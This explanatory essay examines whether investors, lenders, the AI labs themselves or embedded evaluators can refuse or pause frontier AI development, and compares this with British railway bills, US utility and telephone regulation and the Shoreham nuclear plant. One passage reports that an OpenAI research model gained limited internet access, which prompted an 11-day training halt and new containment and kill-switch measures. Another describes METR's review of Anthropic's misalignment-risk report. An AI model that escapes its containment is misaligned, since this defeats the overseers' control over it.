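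Fried doesn't expect the present directors to do anything "crazy" soon. He worries about their successors, and cites the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the contract preserved an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Two decades later, that board sued Unilever over the sale of Ben & Jerry's Israeli business. Fried is less persuaded by another common complaint, that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring.

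The attorneys general are the only public officials discussed here who could have refused a frontier laboratory something it badly wanted. They had that power because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation, and Google's AI laboratory is part of an ordinary company, so neither needed their permission for its present structure.

### OpenAI's investors become harder to persuade

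OpenAI started the process of listing its shares in June 2026, when it sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft prospectus, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. It had not published a prospectus by early December, so outsiders can't yet study its voting rules as they can Anthropic's.

Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026. He wanted to put safety and alignment first, according to Revell (2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*), and told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

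Some private investors have been refusing to fund OpenAI. In September the company hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It has since reduced its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Some investors cut their commitments when AI shares fell at the end of October (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By December OpenAI had received about $11 billion, a little over a third of the original target. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients was interested (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

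These investors objected to the price and to how much cash OpenAI needs. None of the reports mentions danger to anyone else. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the fund manager Coatue were still leading the round, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Anthropic raised more than $100 billion the same month, so money that one laboratory can't attract may go to another. Anthropic's valuation was $1.5 trillion, though, instead of the $2 trillion first expected.

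The refusals support Flyvbjerg's belief that investors risking their own money examine the forecasts closely. If investors keep refusing, OpenAI will have to buy less computing, and its development may slow. But it could cut safety research as easily as training, since investors who dislike the price have no particular view on which it should cut.

### What lenders can refuse

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, an investment firm that had financed other data centres for Oracle, would not back the campus in Saline Township after talks stalled. Oracle said that the developer had chosen a better partner. Either way, the project had secured financing four months later.

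Lenders can also charge more. One extra percentage point of interest on the $368 billion of bonds that hyperscalers and data-centre developers had sold by late October would have cost $3.7 billion a year, or about half a percent of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend on capital. An increase of that size would hardly affect companies as profitable as Microsoft, but a developer with one tenant and a lot of debt might have to abandon its project.

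Once a lender has handed over the money, its power depends on the contract. Buyers of a hyperscaler's ordinary bonds usually have no say over how it spends the money. Lenders to a single project normally have more, because they can attach conditions to each installment of the loan and seize the buildings or chips if the borrower defaults. A default usually means a missed payment, a broken financial promise or something similar, and training a dangerous model doesn't ordinarily count as one.

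Lenders can even have a financial interest in the release of a dangerous model. The company that Apollo and Blackstone set up to buy Google's chips for Anthropic repays its loans out of Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic kept a profitable model off the market for a year because it was dangerous, it would lose revenue and still owe the rent. Lenders might accept a short delay, particularly with Broadcom's guarantee behind much of the debt. A long delay would worry them more than the model's dangers, unless they thought lawsuits over the model could bankrupt Anthropic.

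### Companies that stopped themselves

Managers have a better record of pausing work for safety than investors or lenders do, although their pauses have been short. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

A month later OpenAI went further. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what changed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI must also review a model before it moves from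 research to use by staff, and again before release.

OpenAI's 11-day halt is the clearest known case of a company stopping frontier training over a safety failure. It followed the Hugging Face break-in and came just after the heads of the laboratories had called for a slower pace, so OpenAI had reputational as well as safety reasons to stop. The company itself decided when to stop and when the problem was solved.

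In April 2026 Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

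The restriction had a reason, and it gave defenders, such as software companies with repairs to make, a useful two-month head start. It ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. But Anthropic kept developing the restricted model throughout and served paying customers with other models.

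A written promise to pause has proved less durable. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recalls that employees compared the policy to the ropes that tied Ulysses to his mast and kept him from steering towards the sirens. In February 2026, Time reported, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors raced ahead.

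The October prospectus follows the same reasoning. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A month later, Amodei nonetheless announced the delay to Anthropic's next frontier model. A company can be more cautious than its policy requires, or abandon a policy that requires caution, and the public has no way to compel the first or prevent the second.

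### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Both companies have since let outsiders observe them from the inside. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

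OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each may examine an agreed part of OpenAI's work and publish what it finds, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Anthropic concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In a review published on 20 October, METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic listed its shares a month later. Investors could read the review before buying,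 which they couldn't have done a year earlier, but it did not oblige Anthropic to change anything.

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. The three feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI denied that safety concerns or speaking out had anything to do with its decision. Even if that is true, an employee who is unsure of the rules now has a reason to tell an evaluator less.

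Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast these arrangements with a rocket launch, where the controllers at each station answer in turn and any one of them can stop the launch by saying "no-go", without having to persuade the others first. Anthropic and OpenAI could give evaluators the same power by contract, perhaps only over the largest training runs. So far they have given evaluators only desks, access to documents and the right to publish.

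## What privately built railways show

Anthropic and OpenAI decide how much power their evaluators have, because neither company needs an evaluator's consent to train a model. The companies that built Britain's railways were also private, but they couldn't lay track between towns without an Act of Parliament. Either House could reject a railway bill, and each rejected some.

### Why a private railway needed Parliament

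Individuals provided almost all the money for British railways, while governments in other countries helped to pay, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias. In 1847, the peak year, investors put about £44 million into British railways, when the national budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko compares that to more than $1 trillion in the American economy of 2010, which implies about 7% of GDP. The four largest hyperscalers are spending about a third as much as a share of GDP.

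Railway promoters couldn't secure a route with money alone, because a railway needs an unbroken strip of land and any owner along it could block the line or demand a very high price. They wanted the power of compulsory purchase, which would let them make owners sell, and only Parliament could grant it.

They also wanted limited liability, which caps a shareholder's loss at the price of the shares. An 1844 law let companies register without an Act, but registered companies couldn't offer limited liability until 1855. Investors valued it. The Economist recalled in 1848 that bank debts had ruined some bank shareholders, while railway shareholders risked only what they had agreed to pay.

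Parliament was full of landowners, who disliked letting a private company take someone's property. In *The Railway Mania of the 1860s*, Odlyzko argues that members thought only a working railway that served the public could justify taking the property. They therefore wanted proof that the promoters could finish the line and keep it running.

### How a railway bill got through

A private bill concerns a particular company, person or place. By the mid-1840s a railway's bill went through five stages:

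1. By 30 November the promoters deposited plans of the route and a list of people who had contracted to buy shares.
2. Parliament checked the application against its Standing Orders, the rules that each House makes for itself. Promoters had to estimate the line's cost and revenue, show contracts for at least 75% of the share capital, and deposit a tenth of that sum.
3. A Commons committee heard witnesses for and against the line, then approved or rejected it.
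4. The whole House voted, nearly always as the committee recommended.
5. The House of Lords examined the bill in its turn.

Opponents looked for mistakes at every stage. Tring Local History's *Curzon Street Station, Birmingham, the original* quotes F. R. Conder's 1868 memoir, in which he recalls opponents paying for tracings of all the deposited plans to expose inconsistencies. In the 1845 session, 39 of 224 railway bills failed the Standing Orders check.

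The committee stage was often a fight between rival railways. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel appeared before committees 233 times, according to UK Parliament's *Full steam ahead*. Galton estimated in an official 1859 survey, *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*, that parliamentary and legal expenses made up about 6% of the cost of construction. Companies had raised £325 million by then, so investors paid something like £20 million for a process that gave the public a chance to refuse.

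### Two famous refusals

The first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway failed because the railway's engineer, George Stephenson, couldn't answer the committee's questions about his survey. UK Parliament dates the defeat to 1824, but the committee heard the bill in the spring of 1825. The promoters hired new surveyors, moved the route away from some estates whose owners opposed it, and won over the Marquess of Stafford, who had a large interest in a competing canal and bought a thousand shares in the railway. They got their Act in 1826.

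A Commons committee spent 57 days on the Great Western Railway's bill in 1834. The bill covered only the two ends of the line, from London to Reading and from Bath to Bristol, and left the middle for later. According to an opponent's Commons speech in Hansard, the official report of debates, the promoters had already moved the proposed London terminus from Vauxhall to Brompton to placate two lords and several MPs. The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords rejected it. A year later the promoters returned with a plan for the whole line, and the Lords passed it after a committee had sat for 41 days. Hansard records Lord Kenyon's complaint that many peers had turned up only at the end and voted without knowing the merits.

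Both refusals lasted about a year, and both companies came back with a better plan. Other opponents used the threat of refusal to win conditions. Oxford and Cambridge universities obtained clauses meant to let them control their students' railway trips to London. The poet William Wordsworth failed to keep the railway out of the Lake District.

Parliament never voted on whether Britain should have railways. Colonel Sibthorp, an MP, opposed every railway company on principle, but other members mostly laughed at him. A committee could refuse a line, much as a county board can refuse a data centre, but the next committee might approve a different one.

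### Parliament during the railway mania

Good harvests and cheap credit set off a rush to invest in railways in the mid-1840s. Promoters submitted about 800 schemes by the deadline in November 1845. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, count 210 bills before committees in the 1845 session and 508 in 1846. (UK Parliament's *Fire and steam* puts more than 700 bills in 1846 alone, which is probably the total for both years.)

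Committees approved only about half of these bills, but in 1846 alone Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of track, more than twice the length of all the railways open three years earlier.

The committees had too little time. The median committee of 1845 sat for eight working days, while the Great Western's had needed 57. Parliament also stopped requiring revenue estimates in 1846, just when the number of schemes peaked.

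Many MPs had a stake in the results. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage used the shareholder lists that companies deposited to identify 42 MPs with railway investments in 1845 and 120 in 1846, out of 658. The historian John Kellett, quoted by The Victorian Web, puts the "railway interest", which also included engineers and contractors, at between 50 and 150 MPs.

From 1844 Parliament tried to prevent conflicts of interest by sending each group of competing lines to a committee of five MPs, who had to declare that neither they nor their constituents had an interest in the lines. As far as Esteves and Geisler Mesevage can tell, nobody broke this rule, but MPs could get round it by trading favours. An MP for Yorkshire judging a Cornish line, for example, could support it in return for similar help from an MP for Cornwall judging a Yorkshire line.

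Committees didn't record individual votes on these bills, so the researchers looked for vote trading indirectly. They identified MPs who were judging one another's lines and found that those MPs' projects tended to succeed together. They estimate that vote trading accounts for 73 of the approvals over the two sessions, or nearly a quarter. The companies that benefited were also worth less on the stock market than others, which suggests that MPs weren't simply helping one another's good projects. Something else those MPs had in common could explain part of the pattern, though the researchers tested several such explanations.

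In 1844 the Board of Trade, the government's department for commerce, set up a small board to report on competing railway schemes, and this board might have taken a wider view. Lord Granville Somerset told the Commons in February 1845 that ministers had never meant its decisions to be final, according to Hansard. The prime minister, Robert Peel, thought any government would do harm by using its influence in such matters. Ministers abandoned the reports within months.

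That left nobody to decide how many railways the country needed. The economist Mark Casson estimates that 13,000 miles of well-planned track could have served Britain as well as the 20,000 it eventually built. Odlyzko doubts that a modest change of policy in the 1840s would have achieved this, because hardly anyone then understood how railway traffic grew. Parliament did better in 1864, when it faced 259 proposals for underground lines in and around London. The two Houses appointed one joint committee to consider them together, and it advised against many.

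### How many miles, and how many were never built

Histories of the mania give different mileages, mostly because they cover different years.

| Miles authorised | What the figure covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 4,538 | 1846 only | Galton |
| 8,592 | 1845–47 (UK Parliament rounds it to 8,590) | Galton |
| 9,397 | 1844–47 | Galton |
| 9,461 | 1844–47, from slightly different yearly figures | FRED |
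| Almost 12,000 | 1844–48, plus about 2,000 miles already open | Odlyzko |

The popular claim that Parliament authorised 9,500 miles of new railway in 1846 probably comes from *Mileage of New Railway Lines Authorized by Parliament for Great Britain*, a FRED data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. The true figure is less than half that.

Popular accounts also tend to say that companies never built about a third of the authorised railways. Galton's tables imply a higher share for the mania. Of the 8,592 miles authorised in 1845–47, companies had opened 4,920, or 57%, by the end of 1858. They had formally abandoned 1,560 miles and let their powers expire on another 1,966, so at least 41% went unbuilt under the original Acts. The figure of a third fits only if the total includes every line authorised up to 1848, because nearly all the earlier lines opened. Companies may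 have built some of the unbuilt lines later under new Acts.

By the end of 1858, trains were running on 88% of the railway mileage Parliament authorised in 1845, 49% of that authorised in 1846 and 23% of that authorised in 1847. A shortage of money stopped most of the rest. This is better evidence that private risk capital can act as a check than anything in the record of AI financing so far. But investors withheld money only after they had lost a great deal.

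### What investors lost

An index of railway shares fell 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. Charlotte Brontë owned shares originally priced at £50 that rose to £120 and then fell to £20. According to Odlyzko, construction cost about 50% more than forecast and revenue was 30–40% lower than forecast.

The research site Railway Mania argues that most of the capital came from experienced investors, often with local knowledge. They had also seen the smaller railway mania of the 1830s, which *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes as a wild speculation that made money for its investors. Critics in the 1840s mostly warned that the country would run out of capital, and few asked whether enough passengers would come.

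Parliament and investors each relied on the other's judgement. Committees treated a long list of shareholders as evidence that a line was sound, while a trade paper told its readers in 1845 that lines which passed Parliament "may be looked upon as profitable investments". But promoters padded their lists with people who couldn't pay. Thorpe, in *Parliamentary papers and Railway Mania*, describes a select committee questioning a man who had signed up for £1,500 of shares with no apparent means of paying. Similarly, a lender today may take a data centre's permits as a good sign, and a county board may assume that a bank has checked the developer's finances.

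Parliament later weakened its test. In 1858 it dropped the shareholder lists and asked only for a deposit of 8% of the share capital. In 1861 a lawyer named Robert Baxter persuaded parliamentary clerks that a lender could make the deposit in its own name, so promoters no longer had to put much of their own money at risk. MPs found out by accident three years later. Another mania and crash followed. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) concludes from the three manias that greedy investors never learn.

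### Conditions on lines not yet authorised

In 1844 a Commons committee under William Gladstone, the future prime minister, proposed attaching conditions to the powers that new railways would receive. The Victorian Web reproduces its resolutions. The resulting Act required new lines to run a train every weekday at a penny a mile or less. After 21 years, the government could cut a company's fares if its profits had reached 10% of its capital, and could also buy the line. The conditions didn't bind companies that had received their powers in earlier years.

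Governments never used the powers over fares or purchase. A royal commission advised against state purchase in 1867, and the railways passed into state ownership only in 1948, under a new law. The requirement to run cheap trains was more successful because it applied from the start, and no minister had to confront the industry first.

### Land and loans for American railways

American railways got more help from government, and the public had fewer chances to refuse them. States chartered most of the companies, and some stopped deciding case by case. An 1850 New York law let any group that met fixed conditions form a railway company with the power to take land, without legislators voting on each line.

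The railway to the Pacific did need Congress, because it crossed federal land. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 gave the builders alternate one-mile squares of land along the track and 30-year government loans. In 1864 Congress doubled the land grants and let private lenders be repaid before the government. The companies earned the land and loans by finishing stretches of track, so Congress didn't hold a yearly vote on funding like the one it later used to end the Super Collider.

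The insiders who ran the Union Pacific railway also owned a construction firm called Crédit Mobilier. They had the railway pay it inflated prices, which made them rich whether or not the railway earned a profit. Oakes Ames, a congressman involved in both companies, sold Crédit Mobilier shares cheaply to other members of Congress. A newspaper exposed the scheme in 1872, three years after the line opened, and the House censured Ames and one colleague.

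Federal control of prices came later still. According to Brookings, railways charged captive customers as much as they could, so farmers in a small town might pay twice as much per unit of weight for a short trip as shippers paid for a longer trip on a competitive route. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to prevent such discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled ten years later that the commission couldn't set rates, and Congress gave it that power in 1906.

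Congress didn't generally require federal permission for new lines until 1920, after the network had peaked in length. The regulator that approved the Uinta Basin Railway uses a power descended from that law. Americans won some control over prices 18 years after the first transcontinental line opened, and a federal veto over new lines after 51 years.

### The Channel tunnel

A state can also refuse a private railway because of how people might use it. In the early 1880s Edward Watkin, the chairman of several railway companies, began digging a tunnel to France with private money. His workers had dug more than a mile of trial tunnel on the English side when generals warned that a French army could use it to invade. The Crown owned the seabed Watkin needed to tunnel through, and in 1882 the Board of Trade ordered him to stop. A joint parliamentary committee opposed the tunnel the next year,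 and Parliament rejected his later bills.

Watkin's tunnel is the closest railway parallel to a dangerous AI model. The objectors feared an invasion that would harm people who would never buy a ticket, and had little interest in his land or accounts. Their refusal held for the rest of his life. Such a power can also do harm, since the fear of invasion now looks exaggerated and the country went without a useful link for a century.

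In 1975 Britain abandoned a second, government-backed attempt to build a Channel tunnel because of its cost. When the project returned in the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government insisted on private finance, and the 1986 treaty between Britain and France ruled out government money and guarantees. Eurotunnel, whose investors later lost heavily, still needed that treaty, a concession from both governments, and an Act of Parliament for its land and planning permission.

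Private finance did not reduce the state's power to refuse the Channel Tunnel. But by the time Parliament voted on the Act in 1987, ministers had already signed the treaty and had a large majority. A Commons committee heard objections from Kent residents and others and could change the details, but it was very unlikely to stop a project the government wanted.

### What frontier AI needs from the state

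A railway company could not take any land until Parliament acted. If members disagreed or ran out of time, nobody built the line. AI companies don't need permission from Congress to carry on, so a deadlock there does not stop them.

Railway promoters faced a public veto because each project needed something that only the state could give. Frontier AI developers need or want several things from the state, but few of these are both available only from the state and granted project by project.

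| What developers need or want | How they get it now | What a refusal could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Automatically, by registering a company | Nothing, unless lawmakers change company law |
| Land for gas pipelines and power lines | Officials approve each route | That pipeline or line |
| Federal loans, guarantees and sites | Agencies decide, mostly without a vote on each project | Projects that can't find other money or land |
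| Licences to export advanced chips | Officials decide | Data centres in some foreign countries |
| Use of copyrighted works for training | Companies rely on exceptions in the law, which courts interpret | Possibly training itself, if courts ruled against the companies |
| Protection from some lawsuits | Mostly not available | Nothing, but companies would have to bear the risk |
| Permission to agree on a slowdown with rivals | Not clearly available | The agreement, but not the companies' own work |

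Limited liability looks like the strongest candidate for a public veto point, because it would spare shareholders most of the cost of a catastrophe. Parliament once granted it to each railway separately and could set terms. Congress could similarly require frontier developers to obtain a special charter, which officials could refuse or revoke. But developers already have limited liability, so Congress would have to pass a law to take it away, and that would be just as hard as passing one that requires approval for models. Developers might also incorporate abroad.

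Railways needed the power of compulsory purchase to take land without the owner's consent. The nearest equivalent in AI is companies training models on copyrighted books and articles without asking the authors. Parliament heard landowners' objections before construction began, whereas authors have had to sue after their work was used. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use, meaning lawful without permission, on the facts of their cases. If higher courts disagreed, companies would have to buy licences or ask Congress for an exception, and Congress could then set conditions. As with the railways' Acts, these might include safety requirements that have nothing to do with authors.

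Congress could still bargain over things that companies want but don't yet have. Ball would give certified developers immunity from some lawsuits, and Amodei thinks some agreements to slow down would need the government's support. Congress could require model approval in return for either. Immunity would matter most to a company that feared lawsuits, and much less to one willing to risk them. Congress would also have to set that condition before granting immunity. Gladstone's committee could set terms for railways still waiting for their powers, but the companies that already had theirs kept them on the old terms.

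## What privately built power and telephone networks show

Electricity and telephone companies needed less from the state than railway companies did. But they had to run wires along public streets, which the city controlled. City councils granted franchises, contracts that let a company use the streets for a fixed number of years and often limited its prices.

A council could therefore turn a company away before it put up any poles. Few councils used this power to question whether their city should have electricity at all. According to the Cato Institute, councils issued overlapping franchises from about 1879 to 1907 so that companies would compete. The power also attracted corruption. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, mention many stories of cities that threatened to let in a rival unless the existing company paid a bribe.

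### Samuel Insull asks for regulation

Samuel Insull, president of the Chicago Edison Company and formerly Thomas Edison's private secretary, told the industry's annual convention in June 1898 that "acute competition necessarily frightens the investor" and makes capital expensive, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*. He wanted a single company to serve each territory, with public officials setting its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, investors charged electric companies high interest rates because they saw the industry as new and risky, and a monopoly with a protected profit would be a much safer borrower.

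The technology also favoured his plan. Early power stations could supply only nearby customers, but alternating current could travel long distances. By 1917 an efficient station produced enough electricity for a third of the population of an average state, so its owner might have to negotiate with dozens of councils. With a state commission, the owner would negotiate with only one body.

Utilities also expected states to be friendlier than cities. Wallsten (2007), in *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States*, quotes a historian who says companies thought state regulation would be "least onerous". He adds that most would have preferred no price regulation.

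Massachusetts had had a weak regulator since 1887. The first strong commissions came in 1907, in Wisconsin and New York. (Lyon and Wilson date New York's to 1905, when the state set up a smaller body that the 1907 commission replaced.) Another 22 states followed between 1911 and 1915. Reformers angry about corrupt councils wanted state commissions as much as Insull did, which helps explain why the commissions spread so fast.

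### The holding companies

State commissions could set the price of electricity within their states. By the late 1920s, however, most of the industry belonged to holding companies, which owned controlling stakes in power companies across many states, often through several layers of intermediate companies.

Suppose every company in such a pyramid raises half its money by borrowing and half by selling shares, and half the shares are enough for control. An investor with $1 million can then control a company worth $4 million. If that company invests in the same way, it can control one worth $16 million, which can in turn control a third worth $64 million. Lenders at each layer have first claim on the profits, so a modest fall in profits at the bottom can wipe out the shareholders at the top.

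Holding companies also charged their local subsidiaries for management and engineering. The subsidiaries passed these fees on to customers as costs, and a state commission had little authority over a parent company based elsewhere. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't set the price of electricity sold wholesale across state lines.

Insull's largest holding company collapsed in 1932, and many small investors lost their savings. He fled to Europe, and after his return juries acquitted him of fraud. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935. It forced most holding companies to shrink to a single connected system, and a companion law gave a federal commission control over interstate wholesale prices. The industry that had asked for state regulation fought the holding company act hard, and some utilities sent Congress telegrams signed with names taken from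 city directories.

### AT&T's promise

Competition reached the telephone industry when Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1893 and 1894. The market share of AT&T, which owned the Bell system, fell from 95% in 1894 to 49% in 1907, according to *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (Pai, 2013). Over the same period, the number of American telephones rose from 270,000 to about six million.

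Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, responded by buying rivals and accepting regulation. He promised one national system that would serve everyone. Only Louisiana had a regulator with authority over telephones in 1902, but 39 states had one by 1913. AT&T surveyed these regulators in 1911 and 1913 to keep track of their powers, and Wallsten used the surveys a century later to study the regulators.

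The Justice Department sued AT&T under the competition laws in 1913, while Congress was considering nationalising the long-distance network. On 19 December Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, offered the attorney general a settlement. The company would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, let independent telephone companies connect to its long-distance lines, and restrict its purchases of rivals. Pai says AT&T agreed to stop buying them, but Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* says it agreed to stop only where the federal railway regulator, which had overseen interstate telephones since 1910, objected.

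President Wilson wrote the same day that it was "very gratifying" for AT&T to volunteer (Wilson 1913, *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*). But within a year the attorney general had decided that the promise allowed competing local networks to merge. From 1917 AT&T could buy competing companies if it sold as many telephones to other independents (History of Computer Communications, *Monopoly Asserted*). AT&T and the independents divided up the country and stopped competing in most towns.

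Pai, who later chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), calls the settlement a triumph for AT&T and a case of regulators serving the company they oversaw. He was arguing against new rules for telephone companies, and he plays down a real gain, which was that people on independent networks could now make long-distance calls through AT&T. But he is right that the settlement did more to protect AT&T's competitors than to preserve competition.

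The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and gave it power over interstate telephone prices. It also let the FCC refuse most new interstate lines, a power that later protected AT&T. In 1963 a small company called MCI applied to build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis. AT&T objected, and the FCC took until 1969 to approve the link, by four votes to three.

### How long control took

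| What officials controlled | Building under way | Binding control | Years between | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices within a state | 1882 | 1907 (Wisconsin) | 25 | The industry's wish for protection, and anger at corrupt councils |
| Electricity holding companies and interstate sales | 1882 | 1935 | 53 | Financial crash |
| Telephone companies within most states | 1880 | 1913 | 33 | Political reform, with AT&T's support |
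| Interstate telephone prices and new lines | 1880 | 1934 | 54 | New Deal reorganisation of weak federal powers |

The starting dates are roughly when companies were building in several large cities. Counting telephones from 1894, when competition began, would shorten both delays by 14 years. Either way, the companies had built much of the network before state regulators arrived. These regulators mostly controlled prices and service and often required companies to serve more people, which is nearly the opposite of a veto.

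### Whether regulators served the companies

Economists call a regulator captured when it mainly serves the companies it regulates. The economist Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that electricity prices fell more slowly in states that adopted regulation early. That could mean capture, or it could mean that states, unlike corrupt cities before them, let companies charge enough to pay for new power stations.

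Lyon and Wilson tested these explanations by looking at construction. Companies in regulated states should have built more power stations if higher prices were paying for them, and fewer if the companies were using regulation to keep prices high, because they would have sold less electricity. Census figures for 1902–1937 support the second explanation, capture. In one of their main estimates, regulation cut the growth of private capacity over five years by 51 percentage points, from an average of 117%. They calculate that the average regulated state would have had 75% more capacity in 1937 without regulation.

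The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The simplest comparison found no statistically significant effect, and states chose when to regulate, so other differences between them could explain the results. *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation* (Knittel, 2006) found that states adopted regulation sooner if they were short of generating capacity or if fewer homes had electricity. Legislators may have wanted more power stations for their voters but ended up with regulators who protected the companies.

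Results for telephones are mixed. Wallsten estimates that ten years of state regulation was associated with three fewer telephones per hundred people, when the national average was about six. But states that required approval for mergers had about three more per hundred, perhaps because the rule slowed AT&T's purchases of its rivals.

Power companies still have strong reasons to influence their regulators. They gave $115 million to state candidates and parties in the 2018 election cycle, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Power Play* (2023). The 1935 Act had barred these donations, and its repeal in 2005 made them legal in 30 states. In 2021 federal prosecutors charged FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and it admitted paying $4.3 million to the incoming chairman of the state's utility commission in return for his help.

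### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The public once stopped a privately financed power plant outright, but only after its owner had finished building it. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the plant in the mid-1960s for a site at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, New York. Most of the figures below come from the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996), and the 1977 estimate comes from News 12's *Power of the People*.

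| Date | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $65–75 million | – |
| 1967 | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969, after LILCO chose a larger reactor | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973, when construction began | $560 million | 1977 |
| 1977 | More than $1 billion | 1980 |
| Final cost | $5.6 billion | Finished in the mid-1980s, never opened |

LILCO blamed most of the increase on changing federal safety rules, while state auditors cited "gross mismanagement". Interest and other financing charges made up $2 billion of the final cost because the company had to keep borrowing during the delays.

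#### How the county stopped it

The public had a chance to object before construction began. Federal officials held 70 hearings over three years before giving LILCO a permit in 1973. Most local politicians supported the plant then. The county legislature once backed it 16 to two, but by the end 17 of its 18 members opposed it.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A few months later about 15,000 people protested at the Shoreham plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, tightened its emergency planning rules to require operators to get local governments to cooperate on an evacuation plan, as IEEE Spectrum's *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant* explains.

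Suffolk County had no authority over reactor safety, but this rule let it block the plant by doing nothing. In 1983 the county decided that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely, since people living east of the plant would have to drive past it to leave. It told the NRC that the necessary emergency preparations did not exist and never would. Governor Mario Cuomo's administration also refused to take part. LILCO ran its own evacuation drills, with employees playing emergency workers.

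The NRC let the plant run at up to 5% of full power in 1985, although this made the reactor radioactive and therefore more expensive to dismantle. LILCO's slow repairs after a hurricane that September made residents doubt that it could handle a nuclear accident. The Chernobyl disaster followed in April 1986. That summer the state created the Long Island Power Authority, a public body that could buy LILCO and close the plant.

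In late 1987 the NRC changed its rule so that it could assume local officials would help in a real accident. A licensing panel accepted that assumption (Los Angeles Times, *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant*). In April 1989 the commission voted 4–0 to let Shoreham run at full power (Los Angeles Times, *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*).

By then LILCO had agreed never to open it. The county's refusal had held up the licence for six years, but the state closed the plant by bargaining. It controlled LILCO's prices and had prepared a $7.8 billion bid to take over the company, as Time reported in 1988. LILCO sold the plant to the public authority for $1, and in return the state let it raise its prices every year for about a decade. New York's highest court upheld the deal in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo*. Judge Hancock dissented because he thought the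 law let the authority buy LILCO's property only if it replaced the company and supplied cheaper power.

#### Who paid

New York's utility commission ruled in 1985 that LILCO's mistakes had caused $1.4 billion of the cost, and made shareholders bear it. Customers had to pay the other $4.2 billion over 40 years, which added $424 to the average household's bills in 1994. LILCO also reported $965 million in costs for closing and dismantling the plant and for property taxes, which is why some accounts put the total at $6 billion or more.

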